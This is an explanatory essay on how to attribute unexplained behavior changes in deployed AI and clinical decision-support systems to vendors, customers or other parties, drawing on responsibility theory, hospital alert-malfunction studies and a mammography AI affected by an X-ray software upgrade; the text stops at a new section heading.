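# Attributing unexplained behavior changes in deployed AI systems to vendors and customers

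## Who can change a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that an organization uses in its ordinary work, not one still being tested. Usually a vendor supplies the model or AI product, and a customer runs the product for its own purposes with its own IT staff. Sometimes the system starts to behave differently although neither party believes it changed anything. Attribution means establishing which change caused the new behavior and which party made or controlled that change. This is hard mainly because few deployed systems belong entirely to one party.

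Suppose a hospital has an assistant that uses a large language model to answer clinicians' questions about drug doses, drawing on the hospital's guidelines and the patient's record. For months it gives a dose and a short reason. Then, over about a week, it starts referring staff to a pharmacist for questions it used to answer. The vendor finds no new release, and the hospital's IT staff find no configuration change. Both can be right, because other changes could explain the difference. The company that hosts the model may have updated its software. The pharmacy committee may have replaced a guideline with a longer one, or the laboratory's system may have started sending kidney results in a different unit. The hospital may also have opened a ward for sicker patients, whose staff ask harder questions.

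A behavior change is a lasting difference in what a system outputs or does in comparable situations. Random variation, such as a language model wording the same answer differently on two runs, does not count. Drift is a change in a system's behavior or accuracy over time that no one intended, often because its inputs changed. The new laboratory unit would cause drift because nobody meant to alter the assistant, even though somebody altered the laboratory system on purpose.

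### The layers and who controls them

At least six layers determine what the hospital's assistant does.

| Layer | What it contains | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, produced by training, that turn an input into an output | The company that trained the model, which is often not the vendor |
| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the weights and return answers | The model company or a cloud host |
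| Harness | The software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and settings | The vendor |
| Customer configuration | Local rules, access rights, alert thresholds, extra instructions | The customer's IT staff, sometimes with the vendor's help |
| Connected data and tools | Patient records, guidelines, laboratory feeds, search | Several departments of the customer, and the vendors of those other systems |
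| Users and population | Who asks, what they ask, and about which patients | Nobody fully, though the customer decides where to use the system |

A change in any one row can alter the answers even if every other row stays the same. The serving layer, the program that runs the model's weights, is the least obvious one. A new version of it can produce different text even when the weights are identical.

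The table also lists more than two owners. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, describes a system built on a third-party model as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of the system's conduct, in which different participants hold rights. Cloud companies publish coarser divisions. Microsoft uses three layers (platform, application and usage) and generally assigns the security duties in each to whoever performs the tasks there. But a provider may give customers some controls as configuration options, so the vendor may control a setting in one product that the customer controls in another. On its Azure AI platform, Microsoft shares responsibility for model design, tuning and integration with the customer. This fairly describes how people build these systems, but it doesn't establish whose tuning was involved when the system's answers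 change.

One party may see only some of the written instructions a model receives. A system prompt is standing text that goes to the model along with the user's question. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organization in the chain can add its own system prompt, that these prompts can significantly alter behavior, and that deployers and users often don't know about prompts that others added. The hospital's IT staff may therefore not know the full text the model receives, even if they review every line they wrote.

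Companies differ in how much of a deployed AI system they control and can observe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools over many steps with little supervision. Agent developers often control only some of the inputs, such as models and tools, and only some of the processes, such as design and deployment. OpenAI is an exception with its ChatGPT Agent because it controls both the model and the software around it and can see the context in which the agent runs. A hospital vendor that rents its model from one firm and its servers from another has much less information for explaining a change. Employers that screen applicants with AI also depend on several suppliers. They use resume parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models from different vendors, each with different obligations, according to *How Supply Chain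 Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which Widder and Nafus found that people working in a modular chain of components and services take responsibility only for the parts they directly control. This explains much of the stalemate at the hospital. When one side says "We changed nothing," it is correct about its own layer, but the other side thinks it means the whole system.

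Each party keeps records only for its own layers, so even perfect logs from one party can rule out only causes within those layers. A change log is a record, written by people, of what changed, who changed it, when and why. It omits anything they did not think of as a change, such as swapping a guideline document. An audit log is a record that the system itself generates when its configuration changes or it acts, and it covers only the events that its designers chose to capture. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a component, such as a model, a dataset or a prompt. It can establish which model the hospital bought, but not which version of the serving software ran it last Tuesday.

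### Three questions in one dispute

Vendors and customers tend to argue at the same time about whether the behavior changed, what caused the change, and who should answer for it, although each question needs different evidence.

To tell whether an assistant's behavior has changed, someone has to ask it the same questions as before and compare its answers with saved earlier ones. They have to repeat the questions often enough to tell a lasting difference from random variation. With the new ward for sicker patients, referrals rise and staff complain, but the assistant still gives the same answers to the same questions. Comparing answers would avoid a fruitless search for an update that caused these problems.

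The cause of a change is harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that tracing a computer-related accident usually leads in many directions because such accidents seldom come from a single error. Under the standard test, given by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) adds that the test identifies causes without ranking them. Suppose the harness passes only the first twenty pages of any document to the model, a limit the vendor set two years ago, and the pharmacy committee's new guideline has its dosing table on page 23. The assistant would still be answering dosing questions if either the limit or the new guideline had not been introduced, so both are causes under the test.

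Thompson, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, argues that citing one of these as *the* cause requires judging what people could normally expect in the circumstances. Here, that includes whether the vendor should have told the hospital about the limit and whether the committee should have tried out its document first. Because these are questions about duties, the parties may be unable to agree on the cause until they have partly settled who owes what to whom.

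*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes three senses of "responsible" that are easy to confuse. Causal responsibility is playing a part in the events, moral responsibility is being a fair target for praise or blame, and role responsibility is having the duties that come with a position. A laboratory scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin that kills her colleagues has caused their deaths but is not to blame for them. If it was her job to make sure the room was properly sealed and she had not done so, she also failed in a duty of her position.

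The party that causes a change, the party able to notice it and the party with a duty to fix it can be three different organizations or groups. Suppose this time that the host's software update caused the change. The host runs the model for many clients and does not know what a good dosing answer looks like, so it cannot tell that anything went wrong. The ward pharmacists can tell because they keep getting calls, but they cannot change the system. The vendor has to repair the product because it promised the hospital a working one, though it neither made the change nor saw the effects. *Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) describes a similar separation in hospital IT incidents. A problem that enters at one step may surface much later, in front of clinicians who lack the information to find its origin, and the people who report incidents are often unsure whether the trouble began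 with users, configuration, data flows or the organization.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports that suppliers also keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and may not even know that they created one. It proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while the regulated user stays primarily responsible. These criteria are sensible, but they can point to different actors, so someone still has to rank them. In the example, contribution and control point to the host, knowledge points to the pharmacists, and the vendor could perhaps have prevented the problem by insisting on notice of updates. On the customer's side, *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that recording a downstream organization as the owner of the deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers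 it cannot control.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers described these difficulties well before language models. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) set out the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, arguing that when many people contribute to a mishap, it may not be obvious whom to blame, because its most visible causes are often not where people made the decisions.

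*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) returns to Nissenbaum's earlier argument and lists the four levels at which she saw the problem. No single person in a company is responsible for all development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and include other people's code. Finished programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable, and the fault may lie in the hardware instead of the software. Machine learning complicates this further because a system may contain a pre-trained model that many people have already helped to build.

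Matthias (2004) used the term "responsibility gap" for a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Matthias argued that this rule fails for machines that learn in use, because part of their behavior comes from experience that neither party could predict. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since the sale.

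When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. The causes included open doors, an unstable ship and bulkheads that were not watertight. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as a case of many hands, in which several people were responsible and it was difficult to know how much responsibility each of them had. An inquiry can make progress on that problem, but in a true responsibility gap there is no responsible person to find, and better records would not help.

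Matthias's argument applies only partly to the hospital. A typical assistant keeps the same weights between releases, so it does not learn on the ward. When its answers shift, either someone changed something or the inputs changed. But his remark that designers give up some control to the operating environment describes drift rather well. A wider definition, which also covers software that does not learn, is more useful for disputes between vendors and customers. Under this definition, a responsibility gap exists when harm or malfunction occurs and no party both controlled the cause and accepts the duty to answer for it.

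This is close to the main objection to Matthias, that such gaps are usually failures to assign duties and not a special property of learning machines. Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether a gap ever arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity". People can decide to use a machine that nobody can fully understand or control without accepting that nobody will answer for it. Strict liability, under which a party can owe compensation without having been at fault, shows that societies already hold people responsible for things they could not control.

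*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports the objection with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during a seizure. She is responsible because she knowingly took the risk, even though she could not control the car during the seizure. The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and thinks the usual problem is too many responsible parties. On his account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. An example is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. By that standard, the host, the vendor and the hospital might all owe the clinicians an explanation, though the clinicians may not get a useful one from any of them.

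For unexplained behavior changes, the objection seems largely right. Nobody at the hospital could have foreseen this particular update, but anyone who buys a system with six layers and several owners can foresee that one layer will change without warning. Thompson holds executives to about the same standard, under which they need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, not the specific mistake. He proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor how an organization works and make or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, and he also points out a tension between overseers' knowledge and their independence. That tension is acute with a purchased AI system, because the people who know most about the product work for the vendor.

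Assigning a duty does not supply the missing evidence, however. A hospital can sign a contract that makes it answerable for every dose the assistant recommends and still have no view of the serving software. Matthias's worry about control therefore still partly applies, although he attributed the lack of control to machine learning, and here it comes from the commercial boundary between vendor and customer.

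### Why hospital software is instructive

Hospitals faced this problem before most other customers of AI companies. They buy software from vendors, configure it heavily and feed it data from many other systems, and they have had to argue with vendors about shared responsibility for changes. Clinical decision support (CDS), the software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or risk scores, depends on the vendor's code, the hospital's configuration and the data from other systems.

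Many of the resulting failures come from how the pieces interact. Jabin traces hospital IT problems to combinations of design, configuration, workflow and human adaptation more than to isolated technical faults, and notes that a single configuration error can affect many patients before anyone recognizes it. Clinicians unintentionally add to the delay when they work around a fault to continue care, because the workaround hides the fault from the people who could repair it. Missing output is even harder to notice, because a missing alert leaves nothing on the screen to complain about. This is how alerts at a Boston hospital could stop without anyone noticing.

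## Four hospital alerts that malfunctioned in Boston

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston developed its own electronic record for outpatients, including the alerts that remind clinicians to order tests or prescribe drugs. Wright, Hickman and colleagues traced four malfunctions in those alerts in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). The investigators could read the source code, search the logs and interview the people who had built the system without going through an outside record vendor, but they still could not find out why somebody had altered one of the alerts.

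| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | A chance demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | The rule gained two stray clauses | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | A graph of firing rates |
| All reminders | A software upgrade had a side effect | A few days | 859,182 excess alerts | Complaints from users |
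| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 excess alerts | Complaints from users |

### A drug code that changed

Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but commonly causes an underactive thyroid. The hospital wanted everyone on the drug to have a yearly thyroid test, so its alert fired when a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. The alert's rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40.

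In November 2009 the code for amiodarone changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. At first this made no visible difference. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert kept firing for them. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, but the alert would not have fired in their first year anyway. The firing rate began to fall only after that year, and it fell slowly, as some of the earlier patients stopped taking amiodarone and new ones started.

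One of the investigators found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system to people who were comparing different vendors' systems. He chose the amiodarone alert as his example, and it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Repairing the alert took a day.

Both the new code and the outdated rule were causes under the test Thompson describes, since the alert would have kept working if either had been absent. The people who change codes often work on other parts of the record and may not know which alerts depend on them. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend telling the alert teams about every such change, and they also want software that can identify the affected rules when a code changes. The software seems the better safeguard, because a warning helps only if the person who receives it remembers a rule written years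 earlier.

### Estimating alerts that never fired

A hospital can count the alerts that fired, but it has to estimate how many should have fired. The investigators divided each alert's daily counts into the period of the malfunction and the normal periods before and after it. They then fitted a linear model to the normal days only:

expected firings on a given day = a + b × date + c × weekend

The date term allows for the usual growth in alerts over time. The weekend term is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days, because far fewer alerts fire when clinics are quiet. The team used the fitted values of a, b and c to predict the firings for each day of the malfunction, then subtracted the actual counts. For the thyroid alert, the model predicted 33,293 firings and the system produced 23,519, which leaves 9,774 missing. About 70% of the expected alerts still appeared, which probably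 helps explain why the fault lasted more than three years.

These figures count alerts, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times. Clinicians may also order the test without a reminder, so the figures don't show how many thyroid tests were missed. The estimates assume that the normal periods are a fair guide to what would have happened without the malfunction, which is a larger assumption over three years than over 19 days. The method also requires rough start and end dates for the malfunction, so it can only measure a fault that somebody has already found.

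### The lead-screening alert and its missing history

After the failed demonstration, the team graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They immediately noticed one that suggests a blood lead test for children between 23 and 29 months old with no lead result from the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. In 2009 the alert abruptly began firing less often and then stopped, and in 2011 it abruptly resumed. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working throughout, which made a general fault in the record system unlikely.

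The investigators began with the change log, a separate database where the network's knowledge engineers (the staff who write and maintain alert rules) had to describe each rule edit and the reason for it. The log contained no change to the lead rule since 2006. The team then checked for a repeat of the amiodarone problem, but the hospital had not changed how it recorded lead tests or ages.

Next, the team read the record system's source code and discovered a little-known audit log of rule edits. Its entries suggested several changes to the lead rule around the times when the alert stopped and restarted. But the logging routine was also faulty, so the team could not work out the order or dates of the edits.

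At the investigators' request, staff restored backup tapes from a month before the malfunction and a month after, so that the team could examine the rule as it stood on those dates. Someone had added two clauses, one about the patient's gender and one about smoking status, without supplying the values each needed to match, such as "female" or "former smoker". The software treated a clause without values as false, so no child could satisfy the rule. Someone later removed both clauses, again without an entry in the change log, and the alert resumed. By the model's estimate, the hospital had missed about 208 of these alerts a day.

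The change log and the audit log failed for different reasons. Engineers edited rules in one program and described the edits in another, so they could save a rule without logging the change. The audit log did not depend on anyone remembering to make an entry, but hardly anyone knew it existed, and apparently nobody had checked that it worked. The backups were not meant as a history of the rules, but they helped because they preserved the rules themselves rather than descriptions of them.

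None of these records showed why the clauses were there. The investigators suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and selected this one by mistake. If so, a conscientious engineer could have logged the edit under the other rule's name. Testing would not have caught the error either, because staff then tested only the rule they had meant to change. The hospital did no regression testing, which checks that everything that worked before a change still works after it. Wright and colleagues recommend such tests in the live system after any change to the alerts and after major upgrades, preferably by someone other than the person who wrote the rule. In 2018 an expert panel drew up a longer list of such practices.

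The record-keeping problem went beyond the lead alert. The team found that the change log was often incomplete and did not always match the rules running in the system. A hospital that relied on the log to prove it had changed nothing would sometimes have been wrong, even though it was sincere.

### Malfunctions that users noticed

The upgrade had the opposite effect, making reminders appear for patients they did not fit, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. Across all alerts, the model predicted 380,835 firings during the malfunction, but the system produced 1,240,017. Developers had tidied the code that processes reminders, adding a command to keep variables in one routine from clashing with variables of the same name in the code that called it. They wanted the software to be easier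 to maintain and expected clinicians to see no difference. Many users complained at once, and the fault was gone within a few days. The cause was probably easier to guess because the spike began with the upgrade, although the hospital had considered the upgrade low-risk.

Users reported the antiplatelet alert just as quickly, but the cause took much longer to find. The alert suggests an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who aren't taking one. Instead of listing every such drug in the rule, its designers relied on a classification service outside the record system. After that service's server was rebooted, a database problem left the antiplatelet classes empty. The alert then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, nearly four times the expected number. Nobody had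 changed the alert itself, and its users had probably never heard of the server.

Complaints therefore sped up detection in both cases, but they led quickly to the cause in only one. For missing alerts, even detection was slow. A clinician who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy knows that something is wrong. But to notice that a lead-test reminder is missing, the clinician has to remember that the child should have one, and the reminder exists because people forget. Wright and colleagues compare the missing alerts to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did nothing in the night. The investigators were also surprised that safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of malfunctions that users knew about.

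### The same faults at other hospitals

To see whether Boston was unusual, the team sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Upgrades to the record software and changes to codes or data fields had each contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites. Staff at 24 sites learned of malfunctions from users, while only nine sites had found any through ongoing system testing and six by reviewing reports on alert performance. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not at all confident.

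The survey cannot show how common malfunctions are, because officers who had seen them may have been more likely to answer. But it makes it hard to dismiss the Boston cases as quirks of one homemade system. The team looked up the employers of 50 recent contributors to the mailing list and found that 49 used a commercial electronic health record.

In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues reported a larger collection in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. They gathered 68 cases from 14 sites in the United States and sorted them by cause, using 92 interviews, an online form, data on how often alerts fired, and the comments clinicians type when they override an alert.

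| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff built a sound design wrongly | 14 | An analyst enters a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| The design itself was flawed | 11 | An alert meant for all heparins omits one type |
| A new code or term appeared and nobody updated the rule | 10 | A monitoring rule lacks a new brand of carbamazepine |
| The record software had a defect | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
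| A move between computer environments went wrong | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a finished batch |
| The values of a coded item changed | 6 | Stored weights switch from pounds to kilograms |
| An outside service failed | 4 | A classification service returns "false" for every drug |
| The alert's text did not match its logic | 3 | The text describes narrower criteria than the rule applies |
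| Someone wrongly enabled or disabled a rule, or forgot to | 2 | A flu alert stays off while the responsible employee is on leave |
| Someone edited a component that several rules shared | 1 | A corrected list of heart diagnoses breaks another rule |

In 37 of these cases the alert had never worked correctly in ordinary use, and in 31 it worked at first and failed later. Whether the alert ever worked correctly is worth checking early in any dispute, because a fault that users have only just noticed may be as old as the alert, in which case there is no recent change to find.

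Software defects are the only cause in the table clearly attributable to the record vendor. They almost always appeared during upgrades and needed a patch from the vendor or a workaround by local staff. Most of the other causes arose among the customer's departments. The pharmacy usually controls the drug codes and the laboratory controls the test codes, and either can disrupt an alert that a third team maintains. The symptoms can look unrelated. If the pharmacy changes a drug's code, an alert about monitoring that drug may stop firing. If the laboratory changes the code of the monitoring test, the same alert may keep firing for patients who have already had the test.

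However, vendors' tools contributed to some of the customers' errors. Several organizations had to rebuild each rule by hand when they moved it from a test system to the live one, and the copies often differed. Wright and colleagues hold that hospitals are ultimately responsible for the content of their alerts, although responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor or another company supplied some of it. They add that suppliers should provide tools for monitoring alerts in real time and for finding the rules that depend on a changed code. This division is reasonable, but a hospital without such tools has few ways to meet its responsibility.

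Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and reviews of firing data turned up 17. The collection contains 33 alerts that fired when they should not have and 18 that failed to fire when they should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because users find most of these faults and are less likely to notice an alert that never appears. At one hospital, a tool that checks whether imaging orders are appropriate sent no results to the record for four days because the connection between the two systems was faulty. Nobody complained, and staff learned of it only because automated monitoring detected a drop from more than 1,000 alerts a day to none.

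An alert can malfunction even when nobody has edited anything that looks like part of the alert system. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggests treatment for smokers who are not receiving any. Its list of treatments included varenicline, which existed only as a tablet when the hospital built the list. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, and smokers who used it for dry eyes stopped triggering the alert. The hospital found out because one of the paper's authors happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check. The people who built the list could be blamed for not restricting it to tablets, although no such restriction was necessary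 at the time.

User reports can also blame the wrong party, even when they identify a real fault. In another of the 2022 cases, an alert called for blood-level monitoring in patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops. One clinician overrode it with a comment that began "stupid EPIC reminder", naming the vendor of the record system. Limiting the alert to forms of the drug that act on the whole body fixed the problem.

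### Searching a vendor's system

Wright and colleagues expected investigations like theirs to be harder at hospitals with commercial record systems. Those hospitals may lack access to the source code and the developers, and would probably need the vendor's help. In the lead-screening case, the team found the audit log through the source code. A customer of a commercial product might have had to ask the vendor whether such a log existed.

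Oregon Health and Science University, which buys its record system from Epic, provides a partial test. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of firing data for 226 alerts there and found 21 with suspicious patterns. Eight had innocent explanations and four were malfunctions. The team could not classify the other nine, even after searching edit histories, work logs and change notices and talking to analysts, pharmacists and clinical departments. Neither analysts nor users had known about any of the four confirmed malfunctions.

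The search was indeed harder, but not mainly because the vendor withheld anything. Explaining the nine would have meant mapping every attribute that each rule used, which the hospital didn't have the resources to do, and some of the events were up to five years old. The hospital also routinely destroyed evidence by overwriting the previous version of a rule with each edit, although Epic's software offered a way to save each edit as a new record. The investigators thought that using this option would make causes easier to trace.

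All four confirmed causes were on the customer's side. A flu alert stayed off for two seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave. An alert about missing height measurements stopped when the hospital closed the department to which the rule referred. Departments in this record are mostly billing and scheduling units, so closing one may change nothing visible on the ward. The result does not clear vendors in general, because the study covered only alerts that the hospital maintained itself, not those built into Epic's product or bought from other companies. Some of the nine unexplained cases may also have had vendor-side causes.

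One alert reminded clinicians to prescribe antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease. Its firing rate at least doubled on the day in October 2010 when somebody edited the rule, even though the edit had lengthened the list of drugs that suppress the alert and should have made it fire less. The pharmacy specialists involved in the change could not explain the increase or the later fall to slightly below the old level. Given the timing, the edit probably caused the increase, but how it did so is still unknown.

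Kassakian and colleagues also doubt that testing alone can prevent such faults. They agree that staff should test a rule after editing it, but argue that testing every rule whenever anything else in the record changes is probably not feasible because the changes are too frequent. They put more hope in finding malfunctions soon after they start, while people still remember what they did.

### Monitoring how often alerts fire

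The simplest way to do this is to watch the daily or weekly counts. The Oregon team tried control charts, a method from manufacturing that plots counts against their average, with limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits raises a flag, as do subtler patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. The charts suited 154 of the 226 alerts. Among those, they flagged 18 of the 19 that the expert reviewer had considered suspicious, but also 44 that the reviewer had considered normal. Most flags would therefore take up an analyst's time without revealing a malfunction. The charts' true accuracy is uncertain because they were compared with one expert's reading of the graphs, not with a full list of real malfunctions.

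Counts can also miss malfunctions. The number of thyroid alerts fell so gradually that a chart might have taken a long time to show a problem, and a nasal spray that few smokers use would hardly change the total. Watching the data that go into a rule can also help. In the 2018 collection, an analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand of carbamazepine and found that doctors had switched to a new brand that the monitoring alert did not cover.

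Monitoring data can also settle an argument about whether a complaint deserves attention. Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest, connects its infusion pumps to its Epic health record, so that a nurse can scan a barcode and have the ordered settings appear on the pump. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) reports that staff suddenly found the infusion rate field empty. This was easy to notice because the nurse was at the pump waiting for the rate to appear. Someone asked whether recent upgrades to the pharmacy system and the health record were to blame, but the suggestion was dismissed. Then the pump data showed 80 to 90 failures in the previous two months and more than 900 in the first two weeks of the current month. Further investigation found that the upgrades were the cause. Staff tested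 a fix outside the live system before installing it, and continued monitoring confirmed that it worked.

Giuliano and colleagues do not say who dismissed the question, or on what grounds. But the pump system, the pharmacy system and the record all had to work together, and a few dozen failures a month across thousands of pumps would have been easy to blame on user error. The sharp rise in failures made that explanation implausible, but it was not enough to identify the upgrades as the cause, so the investigators still had to look for the mechanism.

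Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a far larger set of alerts in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Using data from the first half of 2023, they screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at Mayo Clinic. They ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and showed the most overridden to a panel of more than thirty experts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The ranking is an efficient way to find alerts that bother people, but it would miss an alert that had gone silent before 2023.

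Three of the 11 were rising sharply. One warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions do not match the patient's infection. Its overrides shot up in April 2023, mostly at one site. The panel was not familiar with this alert, so the team convened separate groups of technical and clinical staff. The technical group found no error in the logic and no change to the live system during the period. The clinical group pointed out that Mayo had changed its policy at about that time, ending universal masking for COVID-19.

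Masking ended across the organization, but the overrides were concentrated at one site, so the end of masking cannot fully explain them. That site had more complex patients and many new nurses, and the nurses there considered infection surveillance outside their job. The alert was originally for infection control staff, but a later redesign made it interrupt nurses too. The team inferred all this from timing and interviews, without the statistical methods that researchers use to separate such causes in risk models, so nobody knows how much each factor contributed.

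Al Wahsh and colleagues proposed a silent version of the alert for infection control staff only. They also found that it was unclear who on the clinical side owned a new alert after Mayo's committee had completed its follow-up. They recommended that each alert have a permanent owner within the clinical practice that uses it.

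## A breast-screening AI disrupted by an equipment upgrade

Investigators could search the written rules behind the Boston alerts for the faulty clause or code, but an AI system that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) has no such rules to inspect. It gives each woman's images a score and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score reaches a decision threshold. In the Grampian region of Scotland, the share of women that one such system flagged for recall roughly tripled after the X-ray machines were upgraded, although nobody had changed the AI.

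### The evaluation in Aberdeen

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian tested whether Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, would work at their local screening service. They ran version 2.0.1 on stored mammograms from 55,916 routine screens between April 2016 and March 2019. Two human readers had already examined each set of images, and a third had settled their disagreements, so the team knew whom the service had recalled and which women had cancer. Mia played no part in these women's care.

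Mia's scores run from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had set the threshold in advance at 0.1117. At that threshold Mia would have recalled nearly half the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The team therefore gave Kheiron a sample of 16,204 screens to calculate a local threshold. The first result, 0.2938, revealed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped abruptly on four of the service's five machines, and the jumps came at different times.

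All five machines were the same model, Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, and the team had known of no differences between them. The image headers, which hold technical data about each picture, showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not receive the upgrade during the study. The upgrade is a convincing cause because the machines received it on different dates, whereas a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each software version.

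| Threshold | Machine software | Share of women Mia would recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1117 (preset) | Both versions | 48.3% |
| 0.2938 (first local threshold) | 1.7 | 8.3% to 13.2%, depending on the month |
| 0.2938 (first local threshold) | 1.8 | 23.8% to 38.6%, depending on the month |
| 0.2712 for version 1.7, 0.4319 for version 1.8 | Both versions | 13.0% |

The first and last rows cover the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration. Only the two middle rows isolate the upgrade's effect. Most of the excess flagging was there before the upgrade, so the fall from 48.3% to 13.0% does not measure that effect. Only about 10,300 of the 55,916 screens came after the upgrade. Even if Mia flagged all of those, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the earlier ones to reach its overall total. The preset threshold was therefore far too low for these machines from the start. Kheiron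 had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model but had never evaluated it on this one.

Mia would also have missed more cancers at the higher thresholds. Of the 303 women in the last group whose cancers the service had found, it would have flagged 298 at the preset threshold and 277 at the new ones. The first human reader had flagged 261 of them while recalling only 5.4% of all women.

### How an image upgrade moves the scores

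A mammography machine records a raw image with a wider range of brightness than the human eye can use. Software then narrows the range, adjusts the contrast and may sharpen the image or reduce noise. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, explain that each manufacturer has its own proprietary processing, often with several versions and settings in use at once. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, report that AI companies design their products for the processed images, largely because clinics rarely keep the raw ones for long. Mia was therefore reading images that Hologic's software had processed for human viewers.

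Mackenzie and colleagues describe the upgrade as a barely visible change in sharpness. They put the increase in recalls at about fourfold, but the monthly rates fit a tripling better. The human readers' accuracy did not suffer. Mia's scores rose, and nobody knows which features of the new images raised them, though sharpness is a plausible candidate. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, a team that included Kheiron staff, artificially sharpened the images going into a different model, which immediately shifted the balance between the cancers it caught and the healthy women it cleared.

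An invented example shows why a fixed threshold fails. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women, eight of whom have cancer, and recalls everyone who scores 0.30 or more. An upgrade then adds 0.10 to every score.

| Score before the upgrade | Score after the upgrade | Women | Women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Below 0.30 | 700 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.30 to 0.39 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.30 or more | 0.40 or more | 100 | 7 |

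Before the upgrade, the service recalls 100 women and finds seven cancers. Afterwards, it recalls 300 and finds eight. Raising the threshold to 0.40 brings recalls back to 100, but the service misses the eighth cancer again. Real upgrades do not change every score by the same amount, so a new threshold can restore the old recall rate without selecting exactly the same women.

In this example, the women's ranking by score never changes. The usual summary of an AI reader's accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), depends only on that ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. A vendor that monitored only the AUC would therefore see no change while recalls tripled. Roschewitz and colleagues found much the same with real images from different manufacturers' machines. The AUC held up, but the preset threshold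 no longer gave the intended balance.

### What each company could see

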